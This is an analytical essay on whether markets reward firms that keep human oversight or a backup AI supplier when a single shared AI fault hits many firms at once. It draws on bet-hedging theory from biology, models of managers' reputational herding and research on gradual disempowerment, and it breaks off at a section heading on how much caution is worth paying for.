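# When automation failures hit many firms at once: does the market still reward caution?

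## Shared failures, separate failures and selection among firms

A common-mode failure occurs when one cause, such as a fault in a shared artificial intelligence (AI) model, makes many firms fail at the same time. Such failures complicate the familiar argument that markets spread careful use of AI without anyone planning it, because firms that hand over too many decisions suffer and lose ground to more careful rivals. That argument works as long as careless firms fail one at a time. If a single fault brings down most of an industry at once, it is much less clear that any firm ends up ahead.

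In evolutionary biology, bet-hedging means accepting a lower average result in return for less variation in a strategy's success over time. A desert plant does this when only some of its seeds sprout in any one year. The theory implies that bad years that hit everyone can favour the strategy that spreads its risk, which is roughly the opposite of the worry about common-mode failures.

The dispute concerns delegating firms, which rely on one AI system for a task and keep no working substitute, and hedged firms, which pay to keep human oversight, a second supplier or both. Hedged firms grow more slowly while nothing goes wrong, and their cost of caution is the yearly growth they give up relative to delegating firms. If delegating firms grow by 10 per cent a year and hedged firms by 8, the cost of caution is two percentage points.

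### From rivalry to shared failure

The dispute starts from *Gradual Disempowerment*, in which Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, without any AI system seizing power. Competition is a large part of their argument about the economy. They expect AI systems eventually to make better and faster decisions about investment, supply chains and the use of resources. Companies that insist on strict human oversight would then fall behind those willing to cede control, "potentially to the point of becoming uncompetitive". They add that firms will stop investing in human skills for tasks they expect to automate, which would make oversight harder to rebuild later. Kulveit and colleagues reason from incentives and do not measure how much growth a firm loses by keeping people in charge, although the rest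 of the argument depends heavily on that number.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models how rivalry can lead firms to automate more than they would jointly choose. Each of $N$ identical firms decides what share $\alpha$ of its tasks to automate. Each automated task saves the firm $s$ in labour costs but reduces consumer demand by $\ell$, because the displaced worker spends less. Integration gets harder as automation proceeds, at a rate $k$. For each task it automates, a firm loses only $\ell/N$ of demand itself, a tenth of the total if there are ten firms, so it automates until $\alpha = (s-\ell/N)/k$. Firms acting together would stop at $(s-\ell)/k$. The model includes lost spending but no AI failures, so it supports only the first step of the argument, that rivalry can push delegation too far.

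*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the Alignment Forum, questions even that step, asking how strong the pressure to compete is when the people in charge have selfish reasons not to lose control. It also points out that a gradual problem leaves time to respond as it emerges. That second point is stronger for slow erosion than for a rare, sudden failure, which gives little warning while firms are benefiting from delegation.

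One reply is that disasters will correct over-trust. In a reader discussion on the website Understanding AI, one participant gave the example of lawyers who filed AI-written briefs without checking them. Some got into serious trouble, and the profession learned to check. The participant expected the same feedback to stop over-trust from becoming widespread elsewhere. Another reader objected that law and medicine are special because they have governing institutions that push back. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) similarly expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations, and controlling AI to become a growing part of everyone's job.

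The lawyers, though, failed one at a time. Each filing embarrassed one lawyer while the others watched, and the others could see a working alternative. If nearly every law office had used the same checking tool and it had failed for all of them on the same day, no office would have looked worse than its neighbours, and clients would have had hardly any better-run offices to move to. This is the argument that common-mode failures stop the market from correcting bad practice. The bet-hedging answer is that the few offices with a substitute would have lost much less that day, and that over many years this difference could outweigh what they paid for the substitute.

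### How a market selects a practice

Selection here means a change in how common a business practice is. A practice can spread because firms that use it grow faster than the rest, or because firms that don't use it close. It can also spread quickly through a takeover, if the buyer imposes its methods on the firm it bought. Firms can also copy each other without any change of ownership, entry or exit. For example, an insurer that dismisses its claims reviewers because a competitor did so has moved from hedged to delegating.

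We should therefore count how common a practice is across many firms, because we learn little from the fate of any single firm. A delegating firm can go bankrupt in a year when delegation becomes more common, and a hedged firm can survive a crisis and then drop its hedge. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) complicates this by modelling selection as operating at several organisational levels at once. A department that cuts its reviewers may win budget from other departments even as the whole company becomes more fragile.

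Differences in growth alone would change the mix of practices slowly. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) derives a lower bound on the expected time that a favoured type needs to overtake a more numerous one. The bound is the logarithm of the initial size ratio between the two, divided by the favoured type's advantage in long-run growth. The paper's types are lineages of AI systems, but the same calculation applies to business practices. A practice that starts at a tenth of its rival's size and grows two percentage points a year faster would need at least 115 years on average to overtake it. If markets are to select for caution soon enough to matter, they will have to do so mainly through exit, takeover and imitation.

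Imitation is quick, but it follows what people can see. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* relies on it as a safeguard for culture, because people copy those who are visibly flourishing. In a market where failures are rare, imitation encourages delegation most of the time, because the firms that visibly flourish in quiet years are the ones that delegate. Some experimental evidence suggests that competition also discourages caution. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players who fell behind turned to unsafe choices, and that unsafe choices became less common at the highest level of private risk. A stylised game differs greatly from decision-making in a real firm, but the second finding is consistent with the idea that danger restrains people when they expect to bear it themselves.

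Unlike genes, managers can also look ahead. *The Selfish Machine*, an essay on whether natural selection helps to explain AI development, argues that evolution becomes less typically Darwinian as intelligent agents direct more of it from above. This applies to firms too, since a board that has read about a common-mode failure can buy a hedge before one happens, or deliberately sell the hedge under pressure from investors.

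Even sensible foresight may not produce lasting caution, because a decision-maker can have good reasons to relax between incidents. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) trains a policy for a single decision-maker who switches a project between AI and human control, weighing quality, risk and the cost of human work. In a simulated run, the policy becomes more likely to take control back after incidents. As a quiet spell under human control lengthens, checking declines and the policy becomes more likely to return the project to the AI. This policy scores better than permanent AI control or permanent human control. The model has no competitors, so it cannot show which practice would spread.

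### Separate and shared risk

Idiosyncratic risk affects each firm independently, so losses average out over many firms. A clear example is a system that each firm has misconfigured in its own way. Losses do not average out under aggregate risk, which affects many firms at once, as when a model that all the firms use has a fault.

An incident at Amazon is a real example of a separate failure. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Developments in Accountable AI*, an AI agent at the company drew advice from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon lost orders, revenue and some reputation as a result. Amazon responded by adding senior-engineer reviews of AI-assisted changes. Because the wiki was Amazon's own, other retailers had no reason to suffer on the same day, and they could learn from the episode without losses of their own.

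If a thousand delegating firms each have an independent one-in-twenty chance of failing in any year, about fifty fail each year, and the number is rarely below 35 or above 65. Delegation then causes steady losses, which one can compare directly with the cost of caution. If instead all thousand depend on one model that fails, on average, in one year out of twenty, they all fail together in that year and none fail in the others. The average is still fifty a year. But an observer who arrives during the quiet years sees no losses from delegation, and because growth compounds, the one terrible year lowers long-run average growth (the geometric mean) by more than the plain average suggests.

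The same thing can happen inside one organisation. Hatmi (2026), in *The Flattening*, describes employees who each become more accurate by deferring to the same model, but who then all make the same remaining errors. Hatmi supports this with a meta-analysis of 379 experimental conditions in which AI raised individual creative performance by 0.27 on a standardised scale and lowered collective diversity by 0.86. These figures concern how similar people's creative work becomes. They make shared error more plausible, but they don't measure it or show how often firms will fail together.

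### Who shares the failure

The two sides of this dispute sometimes mean different things when they call a failure "shared".

The narrowest case is a failure that stops only the firms that depend on one supplier, such as a faulty update to its model or an outage in its data centre. Firms that delegate to another supplier carry on. These firms kept no substitute either, so they escape by luck, and a market that rewards them is not rewarding caution.

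A wider failure hits all delegating firms, whichever supplier they chose. Competing models might have the same weakness, perhaps because their developers trained them on similar data. Lo and Zhao also list hardware or energy supply shocks and a coordinated shutdown as events that could hit many AI systems at once. A government order to suspend a whole class of AI systems would affect delegating firms just as widely. In these cases, most delegating firms stop while most hedged firms continue, at least where the hedge consists of people who can still do the work.

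The widest failures hit the whole market, including hedged firms. If faulty trading systems freeze the banks, a manufacturer with an excellent human planning team still cannot pay its suppliers. A long power cut or a collapse in demand would have much the same effect. The bet-hedging argument works only if hedged firms lose less than the others in the bad year. They can still do so when a failure reaches every firm, because it may hurt some firms far more than others.

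### Two different hedges

Human oversight and a second supplier are both forms of caution, but they protect against different failures. Under human oversight, people check what the AI system produces and can stop it, and in the stronger form they can also do the task without it. This protects against wrong answers, whatever their source. A second supplier gives the firm another AI system to switch to if the first goes offline or turns out to be faulty, provided the firm notices the fault and has kept the connection to the other system working. A second supplier helps much less if both suppliers' models make the same mistake, or if both suppliers rent their computers from the same data centre.

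The costs differ as well. A second supplier means another contract, more integration work and regular testing. Oversight means wages, delay and the expense of keeping reviewers attentive. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who observe that modern AI tools fail rarely but unpredictably. They conclude that as the tools become more reliable, organisations may find it harder and more expensive to motivate people to watch them well. If they are right, the cost of caution can rise as AI improves, even if the hedged firm changes nothing. A firm may also keep paying reviewers who have stopped looking closely and so no longer provide a hedge.

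### What the published theory covers

Published work has not quite applied bet-hedging to delegation among competing firms. The closest application is in an appendix to Lo and Zhao's paper on the joint evolution of human and AI populations. They suppose that people either maintain the ability to manage without AI or rely on it. Independence reduces a person's offspring by a fraction $c$ in every generation. With probability $p$, the AI systems fail in a given generation, and then only the independent people reproduce.

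Let a share $f$ of the people who follow some inherited policy be independent. Their numbers change by a factor of $1-cf$ in a normal generation and $f(1-c)$ in a failure. Natural selection favours the policy with the highest average logarithm of these factors, and a little calculus gives

$$f^* = \frac{p}{c},$$

with a ceiling of one. If failures come in one generation out of twenty and independence costs a fifth of one's offspring, selection favours a policy under which a quarter of people stay independent. Some independence always survives, since a policy with none dies out at the first failure. But the share shrinks as failures become rarer or independence becomes more expensive, and Lo and Zhao themselves compare this drift with gradual disempowerment.

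Firms differ from the independent people in this model in several ways. The people gain nothing when others disappear, whereas a working firm may pick up its failed rivals' customers. After an AI failure, everyone who relies on AI leaves no offspring, but a firm may lose a month's revenue and recover, or the state may rescue it. The favoured policy also works by spreading its followers over both choices and sacrificing some of them, and the owners of a bankrupt firm don't benefit when strangers who followed the same policy survive. A firm that wants this protection has to mix the two choices internally, for instance by having people do part of its work. In another appendix, on AI lineages, Lo and Zhao show that when all members of a lineage must act alike, the advantage of mixing disappears and selection favours one action outright, barring an exact tie.

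*Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* (2020) notes that biologists took long-run growth as their measure of success from economics, so applying it to firms is not unusual. It also notes that the measure assumes an infinite horizon, while real economic and evolutionary processes run for a finite time. A firm with three years of cash may not survive long enough for its hedge to pay off. It is also unknown how often the relevant failures will come. Lo and Zhao call their shock probability highly uncertain because they have no record of events that match their definition. The claim that common-mode failures will favour hedged firms over delegating ones is therefore an inference from the theory, and no published model or data set appears to have tested it on competing firms.

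## The case that a shared failure erases the advantage of caution

The pessimistic case can hold even if hedges are useful, because selection acts on relative success. A practice spreads only if the firms that use it do better than their rivals. A disaster that harms every firm equally shrinks the market but does not change which practices are common in it.

### Equal losses cancel

Suppose delegating firms produce 80 units of output and hedged firms produce 20. A failure then halves the output of both, to 40 and 10. Total output falls from 100 to 50, but the hedged firms' share is still a fifth.

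The evolutionary biologist Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. I. Variable environments and uncertain returns on investment*, gives a general rule for how common a heritable type becomes when its success varies, and the same accounting works for market shares. Let $q$ be the hedged firms' share of output, and let $R_h$ and $R_d$ be the factors by which the output of hedged and delegating firms grows or shrinks in one period. The average factor for the whole market is $\bar R = qR_h + (1-q)R_d$, and the hedged share changes by

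$$\Delta q = q(1-q)\,\frac{R_h - R_d}{\bar R}.$$

A failure that halves everyone's output halves $R_h$, $R_d$ and $\bar R$ together, so the fraction keeps its value.

The cost of caution still reduces hedged firms' market share. If they grow by 8 per cent a year and unhedged firms by 10, as before, their share falls from 20 per cent to 19.7 after one year and to just under 15 after twenty. A failure that halves the size of every firm along the way does not change those figures, so hedged firms in such a market pay every year for protection that never improves their position against their rivals.

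A shared failure also removes the benefit that bet-hedging theory predicts. A halving once every twenty years lowers long-run growth by about 3.5 percentage points a year for both kinds of firm, so the gap between them doesn't change. In Frank's approximation, a type benefits from steadiness only if its results have a lower covariance with the market average than its competitor's do, meaning they move with it less closely. If the two covariances are equal, only the difference in average growth remains, and that favours delegation.

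Cancellation, though, requires both groups to lose the same proportion of their output. If hedged output fell only from 20 to 15 while delegating output halved, the hedged share would rise from 20 per cent to 27, enough to offset about 22 years of the cost of caution. The cancellation argument therefore fits failures that the hedge does not protect against, such as a frozen banking system, but fits poorly when the failure mainly stops the AI. Even an equal fall in output can change which firms survive, because a firm with heavy debts may close when a rival with the same fall in revenue does not. But that would reward low debt rather than careful use of AI.

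### When every firm already delegates

The factor $q(1-q)$ in Frank's equation measures how much variation selection can act on. It peaks at 0.25 when the two practices split the market evenly, falls below 0.01 when hedged firms hold one per cent of the market, and is zero when there are no hedged firms. If every firm has adopted the same system without a substitute, even a catastrophic failure can't make hedged firms more common through growth, because there are none to grow.

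Near-uniformity is almost as bad as complete uniformity if caution can spread only through the growth of hedged firms. Suppose hedged firms produce one per cent of output, and a failure halves every other firm's output but leaves theirs unchanged. Their share rises to about two per cent. With one such failure every twenty years, and the same cost of caution between failures, hedged firms would need roughly 280 years to reach half the market.

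However, an individual hedged firm gains a lot from a shared failure when few others are hedged. Frank points out that a rare type has an advantage over a common one because it has little influence on the average against which selection compares it. The failure nearly doubles hedged firms' combined market share if they start with one per cent, but raises it by only about a ninth, to 89 per cent, if they start with 80 per cent. A firm that nearly doubles its share is conspicuous, and others can copy it far sooner than it could outgrow them. The argument from missing variation therefore holds only if firms are completely uniform, or so nearly uniform that nobody notices the exception.

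Frank's account of fluctuating environments gives the pessimists some support. When all competition takes place in one large population, and members of each type succeed or fail together, the advantage of being rare is not enough to preserve both types. One of them eventually takes over almost completely, more often the one with the higher geometric mean. Both types can persist if competition is local and spread across many places whose good and bad years are independent. National markets or specialised trades might protect hedged firms in the same way, but if firms in all those markets used the same model, their bad years would coincide more and the protection would weaken.

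Boards can also create new variation by hiring reviewers or signing up a second supplier after a failure. But if a whole industry has let its human skills lapse, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, every board may decide to restore oversight after a failure, when there is hardly anyone left to hire.

### Failures that end the market

Growth compounds from year to year, so a firm that is reduced to nothing cannot grow back. A firm that grows by 10 per cent a year for nineteen years ends up about six times its original size. A failure that then halves it still leaves it about three times as large as when it began, but a failure that destroys it erases all nineteen years of growth.

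A failure that wipes out only delegating firms, like the AI failure in Lo and Zhao's model, is the best possible outcome for hedged firms. The pessimistic argument holds only if the failure also destroys the hedged firms or the market in which they would have grown. This could happen if customers abandoned a product for good after a disaster, or if a government banned it. $\bar R$ would then be zero, leaving no market shares to compare.

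Caution can reduce a firm's losses and still not save the firm. John Maynard Keynes described such a case in *The Consequences to the Banks of the Collapse of Money Values* (1931), an essay written for *Vanity Fair* during a banking crisis. Banks protected themselves by lending less than the value of the assets borrowers pledged. Bankers regarded a margin of 20 to 30 per cent as adequate for marketable assets and 50 per cent as highly conservative. Share prices in most countries then fell by 40 to 50 per cent on average, and many individual shares fell much further.

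Keynes thought that there was "a degree of Deflation which no bank can stand". Suppose one bank has lent 75 against shares worth 100, and a more careful bank has lent only 50 against the same shares. If the shares fall by 40 per cent, to 60, the first bank is short by 15 if its borrower defaults, while the second is still covered. If they fall by 60 per cent, the shortfalls are 35 and 10. The careful bank has still lost much less, but if a shortfall of 10 is enough to close it, its caution gives it no advantage in market selection.

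Even so, he considered British banks among the strongest, and he expected people to start again after widespread insolvencies, with wealth in different hands. Survivors and newcomers can still compete for a market after most of its firms have failed, so the terminal argument covers only failures from which the market never returns. The argument is also weaker if smaller failures come first, because those could shift the market towards hedged firms before the final one.

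The outcome that Kulveit and colleagues fear might be terminal in another way, because people could permanently lose the ability to reinstate oversight. Firms could then keep trading for a long time without any later failure restoring that ability.

### Why managers prefer to fail in company

In the same essay, Keynes also discussed why bankers fail to prepare. He wrote that a "sound" banker is not someone who avoids the danger, but someone who is "ruined in a conventional and orthodox way along with his fellows", so that nobody can really blame him.

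Almost sixty years later, Scharfstein and Stein's *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990) presented a model in which this behaviour is rational. Managers may ignore their private information and copy other managers, which is wasteful for society but makes sense for someone worried about their reputation in the labour market. Moreno de Barreda's *Reputational Herding* (2011) works through a simple symmetric version of the model.

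Two managers, A and B, decide one after the other whether to invest in the same kind of project, such as replacing human reviewers with an AI system. The project is equally likely to succeed or fail. Each manager is equally likely to be smart or dumb, and neither knows which. Each privately receives a good or bad signal about the project. A smart manager's signal is right, say, 80 per cent of the time, while a dumb manager's is no better than a coin toss. If both managers are smart, they receive the same signal, because they see the same evidence and the same surprises mislead them.

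The two managers care only about the labour market's opinion of them. A decides first and follows the signal. B sees what A did and then decides. Everyone then learns whether the project succeeded, and the labour market revises its opinion of both managers.

Now suppose that A invests but B has received a bad signal. The two signals cancel, so B thinks the project has an even chance. Suppose also that the labour market expects B to act on the private signal, and therefore infers the signal from B's choice. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the market will assign to B being smart:

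| B's choice | If the project succeeds | If the project fails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invest along with A | 65% | 46% | 56% |
| Decline alone | 13% | 53% | 33% |

The market initially sees a 50 per cent chance that B is smart. That estimate falls by only four points if A and B are both wrong, but by 37 if B is wrong alone. Two smart managers never disagree in this model, so disagreement proves that at least one manager is dumb. A shared mistake could still come from two smart managers misled by the same surprise. B therefore does better by investing, despite a private signal against it.

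Honest behaviour by B therefore cannot last. In the equilibrium that Scharfstein and Stein emphasise, B copies A whatever its own signal, and the market knows this. Because B's choice reveals nothing, the market's opinion of B stays at 50 per cent even after a failure. Its opinion of A drops to 29 per cent, because A's choice did reveal a signal.

If smart managers' errors were independent, the market would put B's chance of being smart at 62 per cent after a correct choice and 29 per cent after a wrong one, whether or not the other manager had made the same choice. B would have no reason to prefer copying in this example, and Scharfstein and Stein concluded that herding requires correlated errors. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, show that this conclusion rests on a special assumption, which in the symmetric example is that success and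 failure are exactly equally likely at the start.

If the project instead begins with a 60 per cent chance of success, B's expected reputation is 48 per cent from investing with A and 42 per cent from declining, even if their errors are independent. The two signals still cancel, which leaves the project more likely to succeed than to fail, so B invests to look like someone whose signal was right. Ottaviani and Sørensen thus make herding easier to explain, but without relying on shared blame. The excuse Keynes described, that a mistake looks better when others made it too, still depends on correlated errors.

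Managers who consult the same advisers and watch the same demonstrations of an AI product may well make correlated errors. The model in *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* predicts more herding when experts' information is highly correlated, and less by decision-makers who already have a high reputation, because they trust their own signals more and can better survive a bad outcome. An established chief executive might therefore keep a hedge that a newcomer would be afraid to defend.

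Choosing the usual supplier gives a manager similar cover. *Reason-based Choice Among Group and Individual Investors in the Stock Market* (Barber, Heath and Odean) recalls the saying that no one ever got fired for buying IBM. Information systems managers bought expensive IBM computers, although cheaper rivals were probably as good, because the choice was easy to justify if anything went wrong. Reputational herding favours whatever the leaders have done, even when it is the more expensive option, and B would copy A's refusal to invest just as readily. If the leading firms in an industry kept human reviewers, a manager who dismissed them would be taking the reputational risk. Herding therefore supports the pessimistic case only where delegation is already the convention.

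### Whether investors and boards accept the excuse

There is some evidence that investors penalise a company less for a recall that closely follows another company's. *Hiding in the Herd*, an analysis of 3,117 car recalls over 48 years, reports that 73 per cent came in clusters. On average, a cluster lasted 34 days and contained 7.6 recalls after the first. The first recall in a cluster was associated with a stock-market penalty up to 67 per cent larger than that for later recalls, though the followers' advantage faded as time passed. The Mendoza School of Business gives an example from August 2017, when Ford announced a recall over leaky fuel tank valves and Honda and Chrysler announced their own recalls within days.

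This resembles the model, in which the first mover takes the blame. But the carmakers in that example were recalling different parts, so they shared only the timing of the bad news. The followers were still penalized, and their penalty may have been smaller partly because investors had already marked down their shares when the first recall appeared.

Studies disagree about whether boards excuse chief executives for failures shared across their industry. Jenter and Kanaan (2015), in *CEO turnover and relative performance evaluation*, studied 3,365 changes of chief executive between 1993 and 2009. A decline in industry performance from the 90th to the 10th percentile doubled the probability that a board would force its chief executive out. This suggests that failing along with the rest of the industry gives a chief executive little protection. But in an earlier version of the paper, they note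 that studies of the 1970s and 1980s had found that boards did discount shocks beyond the executive's control.

In *Luck and CEO Turnover*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Fee, Hadlock, Huang and Pierce defend the older view that boards mostly judge chief executives against their industry. They examined almost all changes of chief executive at listed American companies from 1990 onwards. In every version of their analysis, chief executives were more likely to leave when their company's shares had done worse than the industry's. They found an effect of the industry's own performance only under a specific combination of choices, including relying on press accounts of who was fired and giving heavy weight to extreme results.

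The treatment of extreme results matters a great deal for common-mode failures, because a fault that stops most of an industry would be one. Fee and colleagues argue reasonably for giving extreme results less weight, since luck often causes them, but boards may be less forgiving after such a fault than in an ordinary downturn. The pessimistic argument can hold under either finding, because it requires only that failing alone is worse for a manager than failing with others. Jenter and Kanaan's result is consistent with that, though it suggests that failing with others protects managers only partly. None of these studies involves an AI failure, and none covers customers, who may leave a firm that cannot supply them even if they don't blame its managers.

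The larger difficulty is that a manager whose firm collapses alongside its rivals may keep a good reputation and find another job, but the firm has still collapsed, while a hedged competitor can keep working. Investors' forgiveness could help a failed firm raise money, and the hope of a joint government rescue gives managers another reason to herd. But reputational herding does most of its damage before anything fails, by persuading managers to give up hedges that they privately believe are worth keeping. An industry that might have entered a failure with a fifth of its output in hedged firms could enter it with one per cent.

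## The case that a shared failure strengthens selection for hedging

Hedged firms gain on their rivals if they keep working while the others stop, even if the industry has few hedged firms left. According to bet-hedging theory, the same losses favour hedged firms more when they hit all delegating firms at once than when they hit one firm at a time.

Suppose each delegating firm has a one-in-twenty chance of failing in any year, and a failure destroys 90 per cent of its business. Hedged firms escape unharmed. If the failures are independent and there are many firms, delegating firms together lose about 4.5 per cent of their business every year. If one shared fault causes all the failures, they lose nothing in nineteen years out of twenty and 90 per cent in the other.

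The yearly losses add up to 90 per cent in both cases, but losses compound. After twenty yearly losses of 4.5 per cent, delegating firms have 40 per cent of the business they would otherwise have had. After a single loss of 90 per cent, they have 10 per cent. If caution cost nothing, hedged firms that started with 5 per cent of the market would have about 12 per cent after the separate failures and about 34 per cent after the shared one.

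### Growth multiplies

Frank explains the principle with two families. In the first, an individual has two offspring, who each have two more, making four grandchildren. In the second, an individual has three offspring, who each have one, making three grandchildren. Both families average two offspring per generation, but the steadier one ends up larger. The second family grows as much as if it had multiplied each generation by the geometric mean of 3 and 1, which is $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.73.

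A common approximation shows how much variation costs. If the growth factors have an average of $\mu$ and a variance of $\sigma^2$, their geometric mean is roughly

$$G \approx \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\mu}.$$

To derive the formula, we write each period's factor as $\mu + \delta$, where $\delta$ is that period's departure from the average. Long-run growth is the average of the logarithms, and $\ln(\mu+\delta)$ is approximately $\ln\mu + \delta/\mu - \delta^2/2\mu^2$. The middle term averages to zero because the good and bad departures cancel. Squares are never negative, so the last term lowers the average by $\sigma^2/2\mu^2$. Converting back from logarithms gives the formula. For the family with three offspring and then one, it gives 1.75, close to the true 1.73.

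The approximation is inaccurate for disasters. In the example with the shared 90 per cent loss, it implies that delegating firms shrink by 6.5 per cent a year relative to hedged firms, but the exact figure is 10.9 per cent, so the calculations below for firms use exact logarithms.

Stearns (2000), in *Daniel Bernoulli (1738)*, traces the geometric-mean rule to Bernoulli's example of a merchant in St Petersburg awaiting goods worth 10,000 rubles by sea. Five ships in every hundred usually sink at that time of year, so the average loss is 500 rubles. Insurance costs 800, which makes the merchant 300 rubles poorer on average. Bernoulli calculated that the merchant should still buy it if the rest of his fortune is less than about 5,043 rubles.

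If he has 1,000 rubles elsewhere, for instance, the geometric mean of his wealth without insurance is about 9,760 rubles, while insurance guarantees him 10,200. If he has 20,000 elsewhere, he does slightly better without insurance. The odds of a shipwreck are the same in both cases, but in the first it would take most of what he owns. Likewise, a firm that could lose a week's invoicing has much less reason to pay for a hedge than one that could lose nearly all its customers.

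### Why separate losses matter less

The merchant cares about his own fortune, but selection depends on the combined success of everyone who follows a practice. Losses that hit them separately average out across the group.

Starrfelt and Kokko (2012), in *Bet-hedging*, illustrate this with a mother who can lay two eggs in one nest or in two. Each nest has a 50 per cent chance of flooding. With one nest, she raises either two offspring or none. With two, she has a quarter chance of none, a half chance of one and a quarter chance of two. Spreading the eggs reduces her risk without changing her average of one. But if floods strike nests independently and the population is large, natural selection doesn't favour spreading, because other mothers' surviving nests make up for the flooded ones. If building the second nest lowers her average even slightly, selection eliminates the habit.

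Under idiosyncratic risk, a large population grows at the arithmetic mean of its members' results. Under aggregate risk, it grows at the geometric mean, even if each member faces the same odds in both cases. Heller and Nehama (2023), in *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion*, attribute this general result to Lewontin and Cohen (1969). Dempster had modelled the fully shared case in 1955, with every member of a type doing equally well or badly in a given generation. Gillespie (1974) studied the opposite case, in which members succeed or fail independently. In that case, variance lowers a type's long-term success by only $\sigma^2/N$ in a population of $N$, which is negligible when $N$ is large.

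Most real risks lie somewhere between these cases. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of one user's results and $\rho$ the correlation between the results of two users of the same strategy. If the strategy has many users, the variance of their average success is approximately $\rho\sigma^2$, and the geometric mean becomes

$$G \approx \mu - \frac{\rho\sigma^2}{2\mu}.$$

Frank interprets $1/\rho$ as the strategy's effective number of independent results. If the losses of a thousand delegating firms have a correlation of 0.1, they average out only about as well as those of ten independent firms, and adding another thousand firms would barely help. Concentration has a similar effect. If one company produces half of all delegating firms' output, a fault at that company alone stops half of that output.

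Schreiber (2015), in *Unifying Within- and Between-Generation Bet-Hedging Theories*, describes Gillespie's two kinds of variation as the ends of a scale measured by this correlation. In his example, 500 plants each face an even chance of wet or dry conditions. A genotype that specialises in wet conditions has an average success of 0.8, while a genotype that produces a mixture of wet and dry specialists averages 0.794. The specialist wins when the correlation between the conditions that two plants experience is below about 0.4, and the mixed genotype wins above that. Raising the correlation leaves both averages unchanged but makes members of the same genotype have their bad years together more often.

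### Wet years and dry years

Starrfelt and Kokko use a slightly different example to compare two ways of hedging. Half the years are dry and half are wet. All plants experience the same weather, which they can't predict or adjust to. The table gives each genotype's success on a scale where the best specialist result is 1.

| | Dry-year specialist | Wet-year specialist | Generalist | Diversified |
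|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry year | 1 | 0.6 | 0.785 | 0.776 |
| Wet year | 0.58 | 1 | 0.785 | 0.815 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.79 | 0.8 | 0.785 | 0.796 |
| Geometric mean | 0.762 | 0.775 | 0.785 | 0.795 |

The wet-year specialist has the highest arithmetic mean fitness, but both hedging genotypes outnumber it in the long run. If all three started with equal numbers, then after ten dry and ten wet years the generalist lineage would be about 1.3 times as large as the specialist's, and the diversified lineage about 1.7 times as large.

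The generalist is a conservative bet-hedger. Each plant does reasonably well in any weather, so the genotype's results don't vary, but its arithmetic mean is the lowest of the four.

The diversified genotype produces dry-year plants with a probability of 0.44 and wet-year plants otherwise, so its success in a dry year is $0.44 \times 1 + 0.56 \times 0.6 = 0.776$. An individual plant is no safer than a wet-year specialist, with a variance of about 0.042 compared with the specialist's 0.040. But the correlation between two plants of the genotype falls from 1 to about 0.01, because weather that is bad for one kind is good for the other. The variance of the whole genotype's success, $\rho\sigma^2$, therefore falls from 0.040 to about 0.0004.

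Conservative bet-hedging reduces $\sigma^2$, while diversified bet-hedging reduces $\rho$. Starrfelt and Kokko regard these as two ends of a continuum, since a strategy can reduce both.

### Oversight, suppliers and the limits of the analogy

Human oversight limits each firm's own losses, so it resembles conservative bet-hedging if it also lowers the firm's average result. Starrfelt and Kokko discuss a study of frogs in which females that spread their eggs over several nests had more offspring on average, so bet-hedging wasn't needed to explain the habit. Similarly, if reviewers catch enough routine errors to cover their wages, a firm has reason to employ them even if no disaster ever comes.

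Using varied suppliers resembles diversified bet-hedging, but what it protects depends on whether each firm uses several suppliers or different firms use different ones. If half the delegating firms in an industry use one AI supplier and half use another, each firm is as exposed as before, but fewer of them fail together. This makes delegation more resilient as a practice and so weakens selection for hedged firms. Firms are also unlikely to spread themselves across suppliers for the industry's sake, since a firm that chose an unpopular supplier to make the industry safer would be helping its competitors.

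A single firm that divides its work between two suppliers reduces its own variance, which at the level of the market is closer to conservative bet-hedging. Frank gives a calculation for an organism with two ways of finding food that can also be applied to suppliers. The first has an average return of 1 and the second 0.98, both with a variance of 0.1, and their results are independent. Relying on the first alone gives a geometric mean of about 0.95. The best split gives 60 per cent of the effort to the first and 40 per cent to the second, which raises the geometric mean to 0.966. If the calculation is extended to linked failures, the benefit disappears at a correlation of 0.8 or more, and the second supplier should get no work.

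The firm that splits between suppliers has an average return of 0.992, while a firm that uses only the better supplier averages 1. If there are many firms and their results are independent, selection favours the higher arithmetic mean, so splitting can become less common even when it benefits the firm that does it.

Plants also cannot change strategy in response to the weather, but a firm can keep a second system on standby and switch to it when the first one stops. Biologists call this kind of response plasticity. When it works, it can be far more effective than committing to a fixed mixture of strategies in advance.

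Mixing can be valuable even when neither option produces growth by itself. In one of Heller and Nehama's examples, a safe choice always gives one offspring, while a risky choice gives everyone who takes it either four or a quarter of one, with equal probability. If everyone always makes the same choice, the population's long-run growth factor is 1. If half the population takes each option in every generation, the population is multiplied by 2.5 in good generations and 0.625 in bad ones, for a geometric mean of 1.25.

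The gain comes from dividing the population again in each generation. A company with one AI-run division and one human-run division would get the same benefit only if it regularly moved resources from the division that had done better to the other. If it let the AI division grow during the good years, it would enter the bad year with most of its business exposed. Shareholders may find it hard to accept moving money out of the company's best-performing division.

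The number of separate risks a firm takes before it has to bear the result also matters. Haaland, Wright and Ratikainen (2019), in *Bet-hedging across generations can affect the evolution of variance-sensitive strategies within generations*, simulated a choice between a certain payoff of 1.8 and a gamble with a payoff of either 0.2 or 3.8, which averages 2. When an animal makes only one such choice before reproducing and everyone's gamble has the same outcome, the gamble's geometric mean payoff is only 0.87, so the safe choice is much better. When an animal instead accumulates payoffs from several independent choices before reproducing, the good and bad outcomes partly cancel. With five choices the two strategies are about equally good, and with more, the gamble is better.

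A firm whose AI system makes thousands of small, unrelated mistakes is like the animal with many choices, because it can absorb them within a year's trading. A fault that makes every decision wrong on the same day is more like one large gamble. A common-mode failure can therefore remove averaging both across the tasks inside a firm and across the firms in a market.

### How much caution is worth paying for

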